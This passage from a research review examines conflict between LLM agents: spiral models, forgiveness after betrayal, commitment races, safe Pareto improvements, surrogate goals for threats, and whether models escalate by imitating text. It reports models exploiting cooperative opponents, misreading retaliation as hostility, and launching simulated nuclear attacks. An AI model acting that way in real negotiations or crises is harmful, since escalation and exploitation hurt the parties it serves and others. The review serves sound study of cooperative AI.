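A made no error in this example, since it updated its belief correctly and chose the better action. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) proves the general point with a model of an arms race in which neither side knows whether the other is greedy or only wants security. When one side arms, the other can rationally become more afraid. Earlier writers had often attributed such fear to psychological bias.

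Kydd's model also shows how rational agents can avoid a spiral. A state that wants only security can refrain from arming to show that it is peaceful. This is especially likely if the state is weak or would suffer greatly from an arms race or a war. For the signal to work, refraining has to be risky enough that an aggressive state would not do the same, but not so risky that a peaceful state won't do it.

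War between two states that want only security also requires an advantage from striking first. Without one, a frightened state can arm and wait.

Repeated contact gives rational agents another way to avoid conflict. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe later work by Kydd on agents that meet twice and hold back in the first meeting partly to build trust. Suppose A and B play the stag hunt twice, and each holds back in the second round only if the other held back in the first. Let q be the probability A assigns to B being peaceful.

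- If A holds back first, it gets 3 + 3 = 6 from a peaceful B and 0 + 1 = 1 from an aggressive one, for an average of 1 + 5q.
- If A attacks in both rounds, it gets 2 + 1 = 3 from a peaceful B and 1 + 1 = 2 from an aggressive one, for an average of 2 + q.

Restraint is now better whenever q is above 25%. A's belief of 45% is above that threshold, so the spiral stops at its first step. This would not work if an aggressive B pretended to be peaceful in the first round to exploit A in the second.

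Bias can cause conflict where correct reasoning would prevent it. Suppose peaceful agents arm 80% of the time because they fear each other. If A sees that B has armed, it should put the probability that B is peaceful at 57% and hold back. But if A doesn't realize that it looks threatening, it will think a peaceful B has little reason to arm. If A believes that peaceful agents arm only half the time, it will put the probability at 45% and attack.

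Jervis gives several examples of this mistake. In 1949, when a US senator asked about the treaty that founded NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson replied that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". On this reasoning, any nation that objected to the treaty must have aggressive plans. A year later, American leaders assumed China knew it had nothing to fear from US troops advancing through Korea towards its border. When China intervened, they attributed this to unremitting hostility.

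Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* separates spirals caused by the security dilemma, in which a state knowingly threatens others to protect itself, from spirals caused by misperception. He argues that the types need different solutions. Better information about how its arms look to others would help a state that misjudges this, but not one that already knows and sees no safer choice.

### Mistakes that only one side knows about

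An agent can also misread what the other has done. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study two agents that play a stag hunt many times and take turns moving first. The agent that moves second responds to what it thinks the first one did, but it sometimes mistakes restraint for an attack. Each agent considers only the current round, so neither holds back to build trust for later rounds.

Suppose that both agents are peaceful, that each initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is aggressive, and that 5% of peaceful moves look hostile. An agent that moves first gets a payoff of 1 if it attacks, because the other will attack back. If it holds back, it gets 3 when the other is peaceful and reads the move correctly, and 0 otherwise. It should therefore hold back as long as it thinks the chance that the other is aggressive is below about 65%.

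A single misreading can now cause permanent conflict. A holds back, but B sees an attack. B's estimate of the probability that A is aggressive jumps from 20% to 83%, so B attacks in that round and again when its turn comes to move first. A can't tell whether B is aggressive, B misread A's move, or A is now misreading B's. A's estimate that B is aggressive rises to 72%, above the 65% threshold for attacking, so A attacks as well, and neither agent risks holding back again.

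If both agents can see when a misreading happens, peace returns. A understands why B has turned hostile and keeps holding back until B reads its move correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that misperceptions do lasting damage when the two sides don't know about each other's errors and so interpret their history differently. The accidents in Payne's nuclear tournament were of this kind, because only the player whose action had changed knew that the change was accidental.

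Making misreadings rare doesn't help much. With an error rate of 1% instead of 5%, one hostile-looking move would raise B's estimate to 96%, because an innocent explanation would be even less likely. In later work, Kydd concluded that spirals between peaceful states should be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this conclusion holds when states meet once but can fail when they meet repeatedly.

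A clear counterexample involves agents that remember only the last move. They eventually make peace, because the more time there has been for an accident to start a conflict, the less they can infer about the rival from a current one. But as errors become rarer, each conflict lasts longer, so the share of time the agents spend in conflict never falls to zero, however small the error rate.

### Tit for tat with mistakes

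A mistake can start a cycle of retaliation even between agents that have no beliefs about each other. This can happen in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when both agents play tit for tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move. Suppose A and B both cooperate until A defects once by mistake. In the next round, B defects and A cooperates, because each copies the other's last move. Then A defects and B cooperates, and they keep taking turns defecting until another mistake occurs.

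The second mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both defecting. If both are defecting, a further mistake starts the alternation again. When mistakes can turn either move into the other, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes in the long run, so each player cooperates only half the time. With the payoffs used earlier, each averages 1.5 points per round, compared with 2 if neither had ever made a mistake.

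The result doesn't depend on how rare the mistakes are. When mistakes are rarer, feuds take longer to start but also longer to end. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, so short matches may show no problem. The outcome is worse if mistakes can only turn cooperation into defection, because the players then end up defecting forever, with no mistake that could restore cooperation.

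Generous tit for tat, which sometimes cooperates after the opponent has defected, solves most of the problem. If it forgives 10% of defections and each player still makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, two such players cooperate about 92% of the time. If it forgives a third of defections, they cooperate about 97% of the time.

However, a player that forgives too often gives its opponent an incentive to exploit it, as the deterrence model would predict. With the same payoffs, an opponent that defects once gains 1 point and then loses 2 if the player retaliates. If the player forgives more than half of all defections, the opponent gains on average by defecting.

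Another solution is to repeat the last move after a good result and switch after a bad one. Suppose A and B both do this and B defects by mistake. A has done badly, so it switches to defecting, while B has done well and defects again. After that one round of mutual defection, both have done badly, so both switch back to cooperating.

### What would count as a spiral between LLM agents?

Step-by-step escalation is not enough to show that the spiral model applies. Jervis gives the example of Japan and the United States, whose conflict grew throughout the 1930s until the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Both sides had many misperceptions, but Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept that dominance. Their threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed.

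We should therefore call an experiment's result a spiral only if three conditions hold. Both agents must prefer mutual restraint to exploiting the other, as in a stag hunt. Each must respond to what the other did, or seemed to do. And the conflict must grow because they misread precautions or accidents as hostile, so that it would stop if they knew the truth.

An experiment based on Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model could check the last condition. The experimenter would have two LLM agents play a repeated stag hunt and occasionally report a peaceful move as an attack. In half of the games, the experimenter would tell both agents about the error afterwards. If conflicts end in those games but continue in the others, they continue because the agents misread each other.

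The closest experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent may also defect out of greed. But they measure how LLMs respond to betrayal, which affects how easily a spiral could start or end.

### How LLMs respond to betrayal

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which language models played against each other and against ten simple programs, including tit for tat. After each round, a match ended with a fixed probability of 10%, 25% or 75%. The prompts included this probability and an instruction to maximise the score. Strategies with high scores became more common in the next phase, and those with low scores could die out. The models, all of which are now old, made almost 32,000 moves.

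The table shows how often each model cooperated immediately after its opponent defected, in three of the tournaments with a 10% chance of ending.

| Model | Mostly simple programs | The same, with a random player added in every phase | Three LLMs, one adaptive program and a random player |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.5% | 23.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not included | not included | 62.6% |

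The models differed widely, but all forgave at least sometimes, as generous tit for tat does. They cooperated less reliably after they had defected themselves. A tit-for-tat player that defects against a cooperator cooperates in the next round. In the tournament with three LLMs, Claude did so 64.7% of the time, GPT-4o mini 32.3% and Gemini 15.9%.

These figures give a rough idea of how each model would play against a copy of itself. If the rates stayed the same, two copies of Claude would both cooperate in the round after a one-sided defection about 40% of the time, compared with 15% for GPT-4o mini and between 1% and 2% for Gemini. But the rates are averages over very different opponents, so real pairs could behave differently.

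Payne and Alloui-Cros added the random player to see how the models coped with noise. They interpret the higher rates of forgiveness as an adaptation to it, at least in Gemini's case. But unlike a friendly partner who sometimes slips, a random player is just as likely to cooperate next time whatever the model does, so the best response is always to defect, and a model gains nothing by forgiving.

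The mix of other opponents also changed. An adaptive program that almost never forgives came to dominate the tournament without the added random player, while generous tit for tat became one of the most common strategies in the tournament with it. The models may have forgiven more because forgiving was a better response to more of their opponents. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so we can't separate these explanations. Their experiment also doesn't test whether LLMs can recover from the kind of mistakes that ruin tit for tat, because nothing changed a player's move after it had chosen.

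Gemini's defections often seem more calculated than fearful. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini cooperated only 2.2% of the time, while GPT-4o mini cooperated 95.7% of the time. Defecting scores higher in such short matches, so fear isn't needed to explain Gemini's choice.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025), the models' rate of cooperation fell by about 20% when a cooperative program began defecting in the middle of a game, then slowly recovered. This suggests that betrayal doesn't lead to lasting retaliation, but the evidence is weak. The models adapted to such changes as well as humans or better according to the paper's abstract, but worse according to its list of contributions. Only ten people took part in the comparison.

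### Mistaking retaliation for hostility

The most direct evidence of hostile misreading comes from *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026). A small reasoning model played the prisoner's dilemma against five fixed programs, in 50 games of 30 rounds against each. The model saw the last ten rounds but did not know which program it faced. The researchers stopped its written reasoning after every sentence and measured which opponent it thought it was playing and which move it was leaning towards.

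Against tit for tat, the model got worse at identifying its opponent. The average probability it gave to the correct answer fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten. As rounds of mutual defection built up, it increasingly mistook its opponent for a program that always defects, and its own probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%.

This resembles the failure that Jervis describes. Tit for tat never defects first, so every defection that the model treated as a threat was a response to one of its own. The mistake also lowered the model's expected score. The prompt gave each round a 70% chance of leading to another, so a player stuck in mutual defection with tit for tat could expect about 7 points from returning to cooperation and 3.3 from continuing to defect.

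More reasoning made the problem worse. Against tit for tat, the model gave the best move a probability of 71% before reasoning and 35% after. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying the opponent's strategy, it had earlier rated the correct one as more likely. In one round, its reasoning began with the possibility that the opponent was playing tit for tat, shifted to the risk that the opponent was trying to punish or exploit it, and ended in defection.

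The model's short memory may explain part of the error. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit for tat looks exactly like a program that always defects. The model could have told them apart only by cooperating and seeing what happened, and a suspicious agent is unlikely to try this. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's agents stay trapped in conflict for the same reason.

But this was not a spiral between two agents that wanted only safety. The opponent was a fixed program with no fears or beliefs, so only the model could misread the other side. The model was not peaceful either. It learned to exploit a program that always cooperated, and by the last ten rounds it defected almost every time. Its first defections against tit for tat may also have been attempts to exploit its opponent.

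None of the experiments described so far meets all three conditions for a true spiral. The early wars in Chupilkin's game began before either agent had seen the other move. In Payne's nuclear tournament, a side could win only by taking territory from the other, so each side had a reason to escalate even if it knew its opponent's last move was an accident.

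## What happens when agents commit to demands that clash?

Agents that would otherwise break their word can avoid conflict if they are able to make binding promises. But an agent can also bind itself to a demand. If its rival does the same and the demands turn out to be incompatible, neither agent can back down.

### Two reasonable demands

Suppose A and B have to divide 100. Each submits a binding demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

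A thinks B will demand either 30 or 50. If A demands 50, it gets 50 in either case. If it demands 70, it gets 70 when B demands 30 and nothing when B demands 50. If B demands 30 with probability p, demanding 70 gets A an average of 70p, which is more than 50 when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

If A puts p at 80%, it expects 56 from demanding 70, so it makes that demand. If B thinks the same about A, it demands 70 too. The demands add up to 140, so both get nothing. Each agent chose the best action given its beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. Neither was hiding its strength or wanted to break a deal. If they could have changed their demands after seeing the clash, they would still have had 100 to divide.

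Agents can still clash when their beliefs about each other are accurate. If the possible demands are 30, 50 and 70, there is an equilibrium in which each agent demands 30 about 43% of the time, 50 about 17% of the time and 70 the other 40%. Both know these odds and neither can gain by changing its own strategy, yet their demands clash in about 30% of meetings. In another equilibrium both demand 50 and nothing is wasted, but each agent needs a reason to expect the other to demand 50.

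### The race to commit first

If B sees A's binding demand of 70 before choosing its own, B does best to ask for 30. The agent that commits first therefore gets 70, so both want to be first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that care only about the consequences of their choices as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats. In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw out their steering wheel wins, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

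Being first depends more on what the agents know than on when they commit. An agent can't be swayed by a rival's commitment it hasn't yet learned of, even if the rival made it years earlier. This gives each agent a reason to commit while it still knows little about its rivals and has thought little about what could go wrong, even though all of them would be better off if they all waited and learned more.

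Kokotajlo argues that even a capable agent may fail to avoid this danger, because the pressure acts early and the agent may bind itself before it is wise enough to know better. Costly fights over threats are rare in human society, but they may be more common among AI systems, because a program can bind itself by changing its code, while people can rarely make themselves keep a resolution for life. AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to worry about their reputations. These arguments are informal, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one.

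A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligent AI could resist the pressure by not simulating its rival until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. One difficulty with the idea is that two agents can both commit without looking at the other's demand and both get nothing, as A and B did. The author now claims only that the proposal could keep a small overlap between demands from ending in disaster.

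### Different standards of fairness

If both agents used the same standard of fairness, they could make compatible demands without a race. An equal split is the obvious choice for A and B because their positions are identical. Other disputes have no obvious answer. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a game about two people who want to go to the same concert.

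| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents go to the Bach concert, A gets 4 and B gets 1, which is the highest total. If both go to the Stravinsky concert, each gets 2, which is the best outcome for the worse-off agent. A fair coin toss between the two gives A an average of 3 and B an average of 1.5, which maximises the product of their payoffs, a standard John Nash proposed. All three standards are impartial, but if one developer trains its agent to maximise the total and another trains its agent to help the worse-off party, the agents go to different concerts and get nothing. If Bach instead gave A 3 and B 2, and Stravinsky gave A 2 and B 3, a fair coin toss would be the choice under every impartial standard.

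The disagreement is more dangerous when agents enforce their standards. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's solution allows, while the other uses a rival solution by the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

Stastny and colleagues tested a milder version by training simple learning agents (not language models) separately and then pairing them. In the prisoner's dilemma and another game with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents typically cooperated with partners they had never met. In the repeated concert game and a second asymmetric game, they did slightly worse with partners trained on the same standard of fairness and much worse with partners trained on a different one. In that second game, some agents punished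 partners for following a different standard, as if it were betrayal.

The researchers' remedy was to make agents norm-adaptive, meaning they can follow different standards in different circumstances. Each agent has a list of standards it accepts. If its partner seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again at random from its list, and punishes only behaviour it still classifies as betrayal. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common.

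But flexibility can be exploited. If A accepts either standard and B accepts only the one that favours the worse-off party, they will settle on Stravinsky, and A will get 2 instead of a possible 4. A's developer may therefore remove the standard B accepts from A's list. If B's developer also refuses to compromise, the agents again have no standard in common.

Norm-adaptive agents don't need to make credible promises, because they adjust to what they see the other agent do. But they need repeated contact, and in these experiments they also knew each other's payoffs. They would help little if the first clash did irreversible damage.

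### A second round of bargaining

Another safeguard is a commitment that lets agents back out if their demands clash. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggest that agents could agree to bargain again if their first commitments are incompatible, then again if that round fails, and so on. For example, A and B could each demand 70 on the condition that they both move to a second round if their demands clash.

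Each agent must be able to verify that the other's commitment contains the same exit. If only A's commitment contains it, B still demands 70 in the second round, and A can get at most 30. An agent should therefore offer the exit only to rivals that offer it too.

The exit makes each clash less harmful, but it also makes agents more willing to risk one in the first round. Suppose each agent expects to get 30 after a clash instead of nothing. With the earlier beliefs, demanding 70 is now worth 70p + 30(1 − p), which is more than 50 when p is above 1/2. Without the exit, p had to be above 5/7.

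### Removing the harm but not the incentive

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for a safeguard that leaves the agents' incentives unchanged. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents play a game that leaves every party at least as well off, however the agents would have played without it.

In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it and whether to raise an army. If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so both commissions will raise one. The table shows the countries' payoffs when both have armies and when neither does.

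| | Both have armies | Neither has an army |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each (war) | 1 each |
| Only one demands it | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | 2 for that country, 0 for the other |
| Neither demands it | 1 each | 1 each |

The countries can improve on this by telling their commissions not to raise an army, but to treat a clash of demands as though it were worth −3, as a war would be. The commissions then face the same strategic choice as before, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, the result is harmless.

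In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so one game in 16 ends in war. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these odds or agree on who deserves the desert, because neither does worse under the new instructions in any of the four cases.

For this safeguard to work, each side's instructions must be binding, visible to the other side, and conditional on the other side giving the same instructions. The commissions must also act as if a harmless clash were a war. If they responded to the real payoffs, both commissions would always demand the desert, and a country that would otherwise have got it unopposed would receive a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

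Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching how the game is played, such as a promise not to take certain actions, so no one has to read an agent's instructions in advance.

Some games have no harmless outcome to replace the clash. For these games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, bring in an outsider. Suppose that in a game of chicken, a crash gives each driver −9 and two swerves give each 3. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers write down their moves instead of driving. They have committed in advance to carry out a peaceful outcome worth 6 in total, and then to make payments that leave each with what the written moves would have given them.

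If both drivers write "drive on", each must end up with −9, so together they pay 24 to an outsider who bought the right to this payment beforehand. In the equilibrium where the drivers choose at random, both write "drive on" once in 36 games on average, so the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a point. The drivers share the price the outsider paid. They still lose as much from a clash as they would in a real crash, so they have no reason to play more boldly, but what they lose goes to the outsider instead of being destroyed.

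Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that some version of this scheme works in nearly every game where the players' interests are not completely opposed, if an outsider is willing to bet. They also searched 350,000 randomly generated games for improvements that need no outsider. These were much more common when the players could pay each other, but payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which one to use.

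### Would agents agree to it?

An agent might refuse a safe Pareto improvement for fear of weakening its bargaining position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) argue in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that under certain assumptions it has no reason to refuse. Their agents are programs that can read each other's code. Each starts with its original strategy. If the two strategies would clash and both programs propose the same improvement on the result, they carry it out. Otherwise they play their original strategies.

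An agent then loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate. If its rival won't renegotiate, or they propose different outcomes, the original outcome stands. If their proposals match, both do at least as well as before. This assumes that rivals won't punish an agent for being willing to renegotiate.

The agents still have to propose the same improvement, and they could end up in the same dispute over which one to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this problem by letting each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept and adapt that set to the rival's program. They prove that, under similar assumptions, each agent will prefer a program that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no agent can gain without another losing.

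The value of this guarantee depends on the dispute. If A and B can only demand 30, 50 or 70, each agent's worst efficient outcome gives it 30, so a clash would leave each with at least 30 instead of nothing. If they can demand any amount, an efficient outcome can give one agent everything and the other nothing, so the guarantee is worth zero. The guarantee is most valuable when a clash would be worse than complete surrender, as in a devastating war.

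The assumption about punishment may not hold. The proof compares programs that make the same original demands, but an agent that expects to renegotiate has a reason to demand more, as the lower threshold for demanding 70 showed. A rival that foresees this may treat a program with a renegotiation clause more harshly than one without. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that both sides submit their programs at the same time, and they leave open what happens when one side moves first, as in a commitment race.

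Researchers have started to plan tests of whether current models would rule out such agreements. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to look for models that behave or reason in ways that would prevent safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a February workshop on how AI companies could make these improvements more likely.

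### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement for dealing with threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later.

Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. The adverts would cost Bob $1,000 in lost sales. Bob's agent refuses such threats 60% of the time, and Alice always carries them out when it refuses, so Bob loses an average of $600 per threat. Bob then gives his agent an added goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money, which it values as much as preventing the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. She gets her way as often as before and pays the same when she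 doesn't, but Bob loses nothing when she carries out the threat.

Alice has no reason to prefer the new threat if both work equally well. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this could backfire if a threatener didn't know about the surrogate goal and kept making ordinary threats.

Alice also has to believe that the goal is real. Once she threatens to burn money, Bob would like his agent to refuse every time, because burning the money doesn't hurt him. If Alice suspects that it will refuse, she will go back to threatening him with the adverts. Bob therefore needs a commitment that he can't undo and that Alice can verify. The agent's responses to the two threats also have to match closely, because if it gives in to the harmless threat too readily, Bob will make more concessions than before.

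### Can a language model hold a surrogate goal?

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested how closely they could make these responses match. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in the company's directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead.

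They tried four ways to give a model the surrogate goal:

- A prompt explains the idea and tells the model to adopt the goal.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asks the model to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and then answer the rewritten version. Each step is a separate query, so the model that answers never sees the surrogate threat.
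- The same procedure uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. They then compared its response to the surrogate threat with its original response to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step procedure was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across models, but GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, so its three-step result covers only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

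The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. These were measured in a separate set of 1,216 situations where a model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat, so an agent with a surrogate goal should behave as it did before it had the goal. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, fine-tuning by about 9%, and the simple prompt by a little over 5% when the model reasoned first and by more than 10% when it didn't. The three-step procedure has few side effects because it passes a question on unchanged if it detects no surrogate threat.

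The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on some standard tests of ability unrelated to the task, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on either model's scores.

The researchers partly created the behaviour that the methods had to match. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made matching trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore added detailed instructions on when to give in. The models are also old. The fine-tuning dates from April 2024 and used only GPT-3.5, so newer models might follow a simple prompt much better.

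A matching response was easy to define because the agents could only give in or refuse. A real business owner might answer hostile adverts with their own campaign, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

The experiment also had no opponent choosing which threat to make, so it shows that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that a threatener would believe this and pick the harmless one. To test that, an experimenter could let a second agent inspect the first one's set-up and choose between the two threats, then measure how much the second agent extracts and how much harm it does. Surrogate goals work as intended if the harm falls and the amount extracted stays the same.

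## Do models escalate because they imitate what they have read?

The explanations so far start from what the agents want, know or can promise. A language model might also escalate because it imitates what it has read. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which is called pretraining, and later train it to behave as a helpful assistant. According to the imitation hypothesis, the pretraining text is full of crises that get worse, because scholars of strategy study escalation and storytellers rely on it. A model placed in a crisis would then continue that pattern, regardless of its goals or what its moves would gain.

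### From a guess to an argument

Rivera and colleagues offered an early version of this idea to explain why most of their models did little to de-escalate, while people in similar war games tend to be more cautious. They guessed that the models had picked up a bias from scholarship on escalation, but did not test this.

Panda and Reddie, who both study nuclear crises through war games, develop the idea that models escalate because they imitate what they have read in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), a response to Payne's nuclear tournament. The classic works on nuclear strategy, by writers such as Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn and Jervis, explore threats, commitment and resolve. Scholars have written much less about how to keep an intense conventional war from going nuclear, or how to end a nuclear war after a few strikes. Surveys and war games add to this imbalance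 because they mostly concern situations in which leaders are already considering nuclear use. The literature also favours victory over defeat, which matters because many of Payne's models escalated to avoid losing.

Official statements are also misleading. A government that wants to deter an attack has to convince its rivals that it would carry out its threats, so its public doctrine overstates its willingness to use nuclear weapons. Models are trained on these public threats, but probably not on the private discussions in which officials and experts often question whether the threats are credible.

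Panda and Reddie urge strategists to write more about restraint, ways out of a crisis, and how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war, partly because models will absorb that writing. They call their explanation plausible but admit that nobody can be sure how much each of these influences affects models. They also think it is reasonable to suspect, as Payne does, that later training on human feedback makes models more prone to escalate.

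The argument that models learn to escalate from their training text doesn't include any measurement of that text. Even if most writing on nuclear strategy is about escalation, much of that writing aims to prevent it. Jervis described spirals to warn against them, so a model could learn caution from him as easily as aggression.

### What imitation predicts

A rational agent should change its behaviour when the payoffs change, but not when only the names do. An imitator should do the opposite. This gives three predictions that the rational explanations don't make:

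- The model keeps escalating when the payoffs no longer reward it.
- Its moves depend on genre, names and wording, even when the underlying game is the same.
- It repeats historical outcomes after an experimenter has changed the facts that led to them.

Some experiments are hard to interpret because the wording of a prompt can also carry information. On average, the models in Adl and Williams's Greenland games escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of coercion. But a rational agent might react to such a prompt too, because it can learn something about its rivals from it.

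### A familiar game with its payoffs reversed

In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) changed the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma but kept the names of the actions. In the usual version, two prisoners each serve one year if both cooperate and three years if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. The flipped version swaps the payoffs of the two actions, so "cooperate" becomes the selfish one. An agent that looks only at the consequences should swap its choices too.

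The table shows how often each model chose "defect" in the first round, before and after the flip. In the neutral version, the actions were called X and Y and the players lost money instead of going to prison.

| | Game named | Name removed, same words | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with written reasoning | 0% → 0% | 0% → 35% | 5% → 100% |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 0% → 0% | 0% → 70% | 25% → 70% |
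| Mistral-Nemo, with written reasoning | 0% → 0% | 10% → 15% | 11% → 75% |
| Mistral-Nemo, without reasoning | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 90% |

When the prompt named the game, neither model adapted to the flipped payoffs at all. Their reasoning mentioned tit for tat, which starts by cooperating. When Ong removed the name, GPT-4o still identified the game, and reasoning made it adapt to the flipped payoffs less often. In one example, its reasoning correctly stated that mutual defection now led to the shorter prison sentences, but still had a lone defector going free. With neutral wording, both models mostly followed the payoffs.

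Both models date from 2024, and each figure comes from about 20 runs, but the pattern is what we would expect if the models were imitating what they had read. When they chose "cooperate" in the flipped game, they were picking the action that could send the other player to prison for five years.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports that the names of the actions can matter more than the name of the game. Three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma when they had to answer without reasoning. When the actions were called "Circle" and "Square" instead of "Cooperate" and "Defect", the models cooperated only 36% to 52% of the time.

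The researchers also looked inside a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, to see which action was more likely at each layer. Defecting was more likely through the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95% near the end, before the last layer cut it to 39%. This late rise disappeared with neutral labels. The rise was present before the model's assistant training, so it probably comes from pretraining, as it must if the imitation hypothesis is correct.

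In both studies, though, the familiar words made models more likely to choose an action called "cooperate". Writing about the prisoner's dilemma often recommends cooperation. Models may learn a different lesson from writing about nuclear crises, but neither study tested this. Chupilkin's game would be a good test, since it has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and its harmful action is called "attack". If imitation causes the early attacks, they should become rarer when the action has a neutral name.

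The evidence on wording in war games is mixed. Rivera and colleagues tested seven prompt changes on three of their models. In one version they told the agents that the scenario was purely a simulation, and in another that a nuclear attack would shut them down permanently. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on any model's average escalation score. This could mean that wording matters little, which counts against imitation, or that the stakes had little effect on the models' choices, which supports it. Every version still described rival nations and offered military actions, so the genre stayed the same. With only ten simulations per version, the researchers could also have missed smaller effects.

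### Repeating history

League and Dawson report that in a set of Napoleonic war games played by AI, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A rational French leader would consider the state of the armies and alliances, and would presumably have decided against invading in some of those games. The AI seems to have been repeating the history it had read, including an escalation that ended badly for France.

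This is the most direct evidence for the third prediction, but League and Dawson describe it in only one sentence. They don't say how many games they ran, which model played France, or how far the game worlds differed from the real one. They propose a more careful test, in which the first scenario matches the historical record exactly and later ones depart from it step by step until the model stops following history. They expect a model to improvise more when it has detailed information about the state of the game.

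In a simulation of the Cuban missile crisis in *From Script to Stage* (2025), the researchers made the agent playing President Kennedy consistently hardline. Unlike the real crisis, the simulated one led to small-scale fighting between the United States and the Soviet Union and ended in limited conflict instead of peace. This doesn't show that the model reasoned its way to a new outcome, because the researchers had told the agent how to behave, and writers have often imagined that a less cautious president would have brought war.

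The example also shows that repeating history does not always mean escalating. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a model that imitated the record of nuclear crises would hold back. Payne makes a similar point about his tournament, whose Cold War cues should have suggested restraint. He adds that GPT-5.2 behaved in opposite ways with and without a deadline, which a fixed habit can't explain. However, a model could also have learned from fiction, where nuclear crises often end in disaster and a deadline usually means something drastic is about to happen. The hypothesis is therefore hard to refute unless its supporters specify in advance which texts a model will imitate.

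### A model without assistant training

Of the models in these war games, GPT-4-Base comes closest to purely imitating what it has read, because it had no assistant training. In Rivera and colleagues' simulations, it launched nuclear attacks far more often than the other models, with one attack for every three messages it sent.

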